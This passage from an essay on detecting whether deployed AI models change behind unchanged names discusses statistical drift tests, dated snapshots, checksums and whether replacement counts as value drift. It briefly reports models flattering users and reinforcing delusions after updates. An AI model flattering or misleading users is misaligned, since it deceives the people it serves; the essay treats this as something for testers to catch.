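Some providers also report the probability of each token, so a customer can get it from one request, accurate to within small numerical differences between machines. Otherwise, the customer would need about 2,100 sampled answers to estimate a probability of 30% with a standard error of one percentage point.

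A positive result doesn't always mean that the weights have changed. Someone who tests every day at the 1% level should expect three or four false alarms a year. The same weights can also score differently on different servers. When Kaplan tested an unmodified Qwen model on a second server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower, and the confidence interval for the difference just excluded zero. The gap nearly disappeared when he left out replies that took no position. He recommends comparing models on the same server, but customers of commercial models usually can't choose the server.

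The test also doesn't show why the rule changed or whether the change matters. A new greeting would produce a large S, but S would not pick up a new willingness to help with fraud if no question touched on fraud. A customer who wants to know about the model's values still has to ask questions about them, and can compare distributions to decide when to ask again.

### What a dated snapshot guarantees

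When a developer requests a dated snapshot, the provider promises not to change the weights behind that name, which avoids the most obvious problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, the promise doesn't cover the surrounding software. Ordinary users also can't infer much from it about the chat product, which may run a different snapshot with its own instructions and filters.

Snapshots also don't stay available forever. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept them for only a few months and then required developers to switch. A developer who is forced to switch faces the same change as a user of the alias, but knows the date and has a chance to test both versions first.

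Customers of a closed model also have to trust the provider about whether the weights have changed. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can check by computing a checksum, a short code that would almost certainly change if any number in the file did. Even unchanged weights can turn inputs into outputs differently if the software or settings change.

Old snapshots help testers detect slow change. Suppose every update raises the rate of flattering answers by 2 percentage points, and a tester can reliably detect only differences of at least 3 points. A tester who compares each version only with the one before may miss the change in all ten comparisons, although the rate has risen by 20 points. The tester could easily detect the rise by comparing the latest version with the first snapshot. If the provider has retired that snapshot, the tester needs its saved answers and an unchanged judge.

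### Drift or replacement?

When a model changes under an unchanged name, one set of weights has replaced another. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 still existed unchanged in June, so Chen and colleagues could compare it with its successor. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users described this as killing a model, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Both reactions make sense if each model is a separate thing with its own character. A replaced model can be restored from its stored weights, whereas a person whose values have changed can't be restored to who she was before.

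When a new model replaces an old one under the same name, the named product changes over time. Similarly, a newspaper can move from the left to the right over thirty years as its editors are replaced, even if none of them ever changes her mind. Readers can then be right that the paper has changed, and an editor can be right that she hasn't. On the view that the Assistant is a character the model plays, the Assistant could also change this way, as a role does when a new actor plays it more cruelly. The case for seeing the old and new versions as one continuing assistant is stronger still if it has memory, because the user's notes and history remain when the weights are replaced.

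A defender of the fixed-weights view can object that a product has no values, and that its "drift" is shorthand for a series of different models. The objection is reasonable when a provider puts a separately trained model behind an old alias, since the two models may share little more than the name. It is weaker when an update further trains the existing weights. The new snapshot then inherits most of what the old one learned, and successive updates can build on each other, much as revisions did in Goertzel's self-modifying system. The main difference is that people at the company choose the revisions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, 2025) already uses "drift" for changes in values during post-training, before a model is released.

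A change counts as value drift only if the developer didn't intend it. OpenAI didn't want GPT-4o to flatter people, so the April update fits the definition. It probably did want ChatGPT-5 to stop reinforcing delusions. That caused a problem for a researcher whose August results no longer held in October, but a deliberate correction is not drift, even if the company doesn't announce it.

A list of separate models also leaves out any common cause of their differences. Suppose a company trains every new version partly on users' approval, and each version flatters a little more than the last. Testing any one version alone wouldn't reveal the trend. To explain it, or to predict the next version, one would have to look at how the company trains its models.
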